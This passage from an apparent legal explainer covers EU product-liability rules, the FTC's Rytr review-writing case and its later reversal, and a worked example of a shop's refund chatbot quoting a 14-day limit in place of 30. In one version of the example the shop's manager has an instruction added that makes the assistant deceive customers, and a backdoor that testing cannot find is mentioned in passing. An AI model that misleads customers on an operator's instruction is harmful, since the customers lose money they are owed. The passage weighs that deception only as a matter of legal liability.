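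Proving a defect inside a closed model could be almost impossible for a patient, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. According to the European Parliament, a court can also accept that a defect was likely when the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving it. Good records therefore help an honest builder, because logs that show a correct output may be its best defence.

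A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, though individual countries may remove this defence. A builder might try it if someone had planted a backdoor that testing can't find. It would be a weak defence for an ordinary fault in a rented model, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, including the model provider, which has access to the weights.

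The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses.

### The Rytr dispute

In the United States, regulators have disagreed about when a company is responsible for deception by its customers. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing service. The case was one of five in a campaign called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

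Rytr offered a feature that wrote customer reviews. The FTC alleged in a complaint that Rytr gave people the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could generate many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to settle, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning the company from offering any review-writing service.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers, smartphones and anything else that someone might use to create a false advertisement. He later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requires the FTC to review earlier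 orders that burden AI innovation.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means to deceive, and finds that the complaint against Rytr fits none of them:

| When a supplier can be liable | Why the FTC found that this did not apply to Rytr |
|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had made any |
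| Its product is inherently deceptive | Customers could use the feature honestly, for instance to draft a review and then edit it |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this or should have known, or that anyone had published the reviews |

The comparison with pencils is limited because a pencil maker can't see what people write, whereas Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Few people have honest opinions about that many products. Still, a marketing agency might generate drafts and never use them, and the FTC hadn't shown that a single false review had reached the public. If the FTC had traced a few hundred false reviews to a shopping site and shown that Rytr knew about them, the company would probably have met the knowledge test.

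The FTC reached opposite conclusions from the same complaint after its leadership changed, so builders can't be sure that the current view will last. For now, Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) expects the agency to concentrate on people who publish fake reviews and leave alone the tools that could write them. The EU's image ban, by contrast, punishes suppliers for missing safeguards, but it covers only a kind of output that is much more harmful than a fake review.

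### The refund assistant under these rules

Take again the refund assistant that quotes a 14-day limit instead of 30, either because the builder forgot to delete an old policy document or because the shop's manager had the builder add an instruction to mislead customers. The main rules would probably apply as follows:

| Rule | Forgotten document | Deliberate instruction |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Do not apply, because shop refunds are not a listed use | The same |
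| EU ban on manipulation | Not broken, because nobody used a manipulative or deceptive technique | The technique and the objective are present, but significant harm is doubtful |
| EU product liability | No claim for lost money alone | The same |
| US ban on deceptive practices | The shop can be liable without intending to deceive | The shop is liable, and the instruction is strong evidence |

The AI Act does little about either shop. Both would describe the assistant's purpose as answering questions about refunds. A £40 loss is hard to call significant harm, although a regulator might add up the losses of several hundred customers. The builder must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but customers can know that and still believe the wrong deadline.

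Older laws are more useful to the customers. EU consumer law forbids misleading commercial practices whether or not a company uses AI, and doesn't require proof of intent. A customer may also have a contractual right to the refund the shop promised in its policy. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada without anyone establishing why its chatbot had given the wrong rule, and these customers wouldn't need to either.

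The difference between the two shops matters more for punishment. Authorities that fine a company under the AI Act must consider whether it broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. A prosecutor charging the manager with fraud would have to prove dishonesty, and would need the system prompt and the manager's messages to do so.

The builder's position also depends on what it knew. If it had sold the shop a standard assistant and the manager had added the false deadline without the builder's help, its position in the United States would resemble Rytr's, since the product has an obvious honest use. But the builder wrote the instruction at the manager's request, so it could hardly claim ignorance. It would have a similar problem if it sold every shop an assistant with a setting for understating the refund period.

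In the EU, advertising such a setting in a brochure would make it part of the assistant's intended purpose. But a dishonest builder is more likely to promise "lower refund costs", which an honest builder's assistant could also deliver by catching forged receipts.
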